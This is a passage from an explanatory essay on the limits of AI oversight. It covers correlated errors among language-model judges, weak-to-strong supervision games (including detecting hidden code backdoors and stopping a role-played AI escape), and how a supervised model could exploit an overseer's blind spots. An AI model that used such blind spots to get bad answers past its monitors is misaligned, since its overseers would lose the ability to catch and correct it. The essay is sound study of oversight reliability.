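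The low win rates matter less for oversight than the misjudgement behind them. During a game, an engine may avoid the trap because its style of play rarely produces a ring, but an overseer has to evaluate any output from the model it supervises. All four engines that Wu tested misjudged rings, so if they had voted on whether a ring was safe, they would probably all have been wrong.

### Errors that language models share

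Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

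Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement produced by high accuracy alone. They also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% to 41%.

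Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. When two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, they appear to share an error. As models improve, faulty keys account for a larger proportion of their apparent errors.

A simple calculation shows what shared errors cost. Suppose that two overseers each miss 10% of bad answers, and a bad answer gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share p and their errors have correlation φ, the share that gets through is

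p² + φp(1 − p).

If two overseers each miss 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent (φ = 0), 1% of bad answers get past both. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families, which had to decide how one sentence relates logically to another. At that correlation, 4.5% get past both. The second overseer is still worth having, but it catches about half of what the first one misses instead of nine-tenths. If both have the same blind spot, the second catches none of the bad answers that fall within it.

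Adding more overseers of the same kind soon stops helping. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For the nine judges this comes to 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people disagreed a good deal about some items, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion.

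*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a different panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent votes, and reports that changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Asking one model several times is usually worse than asking a panel. In one test in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes from the same small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

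Correlations between pairs of overseers don't determine how often all the overseers on a panel fail together. Suppose that three overseers each miss 10% of bad answers and that every pair jointly misses 4%. All three might miss the same 4%, or they might never all miss the same answer. Josef Chen (2026) therefore counted such failures directly in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. But 17 is a small number, and a mistake in a problem's answer key could also make every model fail.

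Comparing several models' answers may be more useful for flagging questions for human review than for choosing an answer by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. If a lawyer reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, a unanimous wrong answer would escape review on at most 1.6% of questions, though the lawyer might have to check a great many.

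Votes sometimes work well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent, and the result depended mostly on which models were combined. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with meaningless text is also encouraging, because the text harmed different models on different questions. A developer should therefore choose overseers by measuring which errors they share, since a difference in brand is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

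### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

The best available overseer may be less capable than the model it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such an overseer would succeed. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent, and gave every model one Elo rating for each role. They then fitted lines showing how both ratings change with a model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

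The table gives their estimates for an opponent rated 400 points above the overseer in general ability. In an ordinary contest, a player with that advantage would win about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
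| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is no better than the others, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Five steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed 59% of the time. Smaller steps are easier, but more of them are needed, and Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

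Such a chain succeeds more often when its steps fail on the same cases, because any single failure breaks it. If the five steps always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%. A panel, by contrast, benefits when its members fail on different cases, since only one member needs to detect a problem.

The percentages are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest opponents barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate must depend heavily on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. The opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Engels and colleagues did not test a complete chain of nested oversight, and they acknowledge that many of the backdoors would be obvious to people.

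Using ratings also assumes that a model's general level predicts how it will do against any opponent. KataGo's attacker is a clear exception. If a model had found its overseer's blind spot, it could do much better than its rating predicts, and even these low success rates could be too optimistic.

The differences between the games are more useful than the exact rates. In Debate and Wargames, overseers improved as their general ability rose, while opponents hardly did. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight tasks that favour the overseer from the start and reward its improvements more than the opponent's.

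Training experiments are more encouraging. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion. The smaller models had already trained on each task and averaged 79.2% accuracy, while the larger ones started at 75.1%. Training on the smaller models' answers raised the larger ones to 82.5%, so they did not simply copy their supervisors' mistakes. They gained more on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's, though much of that pattern disappeared after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The larger models learned from a fixed set of answers containing ordinary mistakes, so they had no chance to search for answers that their supervisors would wrongly reward.

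A weaker judge can also penalise a stronger model for being right. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever they differed from its own. It overrated less accurate models that shared its errors.

### What a test result justifies

An overseer's average test score supports claims about cases like those in the test. If the overseer correctly judges 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen answers, its accuracy on similar answers is probably within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. But training a model against the overseer changes the model's answers, so developers need to measure the score again on the latest ones.

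Passing a set of consistency checks is evidence only that the contradictions they test for are rare. Overseers that all make the same mistake every time can pass, and adding a check for agreement between them won't reveal the mistake because they will also agree with one another.

A search that finds no exploit justifies a claim about how hard exploits are to find. The claim should state how much compute the attackers used, what access they had, which methods they tried and whether they trained their attack against the finished system. If the researchers had tested the patched KataGo only against the old pass attacker, they could have claimed that the patch stopped that attack, but not that KataGo was secure.

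People who search for hidden failures should also report how close their unsuccessful attempts came to working. The cyclic attacker's average losing margin against KataGo with 4,096 visits shrank gradually before its win rate jumped. A report of only wins and losses would have left out this warning.

### Adequate reliability and fallbacks

A sceptic can accept these limits and reply that supervision doesn't need perfect worst-case performance, as long as the overseer is right often enough and people can catch and reverse its mistakes. Safety standards in other fields also allow for rare failures. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

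This reply is strong when failures are repeated and reversible. Suppose people recheck a random 1% of the answers an overseer accepts. If a model uses the same exploit in 1,000 accepted answers, the chance that a person sees at least one of them is above 99.99%, however confident the overseer was. But the person still has to recognise the exploit, and would see a single harmful answer only 1% of the time.

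A fallback also has to work where the overseer fails. Letting the same overseer think for longer has had mixed results in Go. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, using about 1,600 visits, had made a losing move against an early version of the cyclic attacker. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the attacker while using a million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five after a billion visits.

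The sceptic's reply is weakest when one failure can cause permanent harm. If each round of oversight has an independent 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of avoiding one for 69 rounds is about 50%. When people can check and undo the work, both sides could reasonably accept an overseer with a good average record, supplemented by random human checks. When they can't, someone who expects blind spots everywhere would refuse to let the overseer's approval be final, even if a long search had found no blind spots. A sceptic might allow it, but would need evidence that failures are rare enough in the cases the overseer will face, including any that the supervised model can create.
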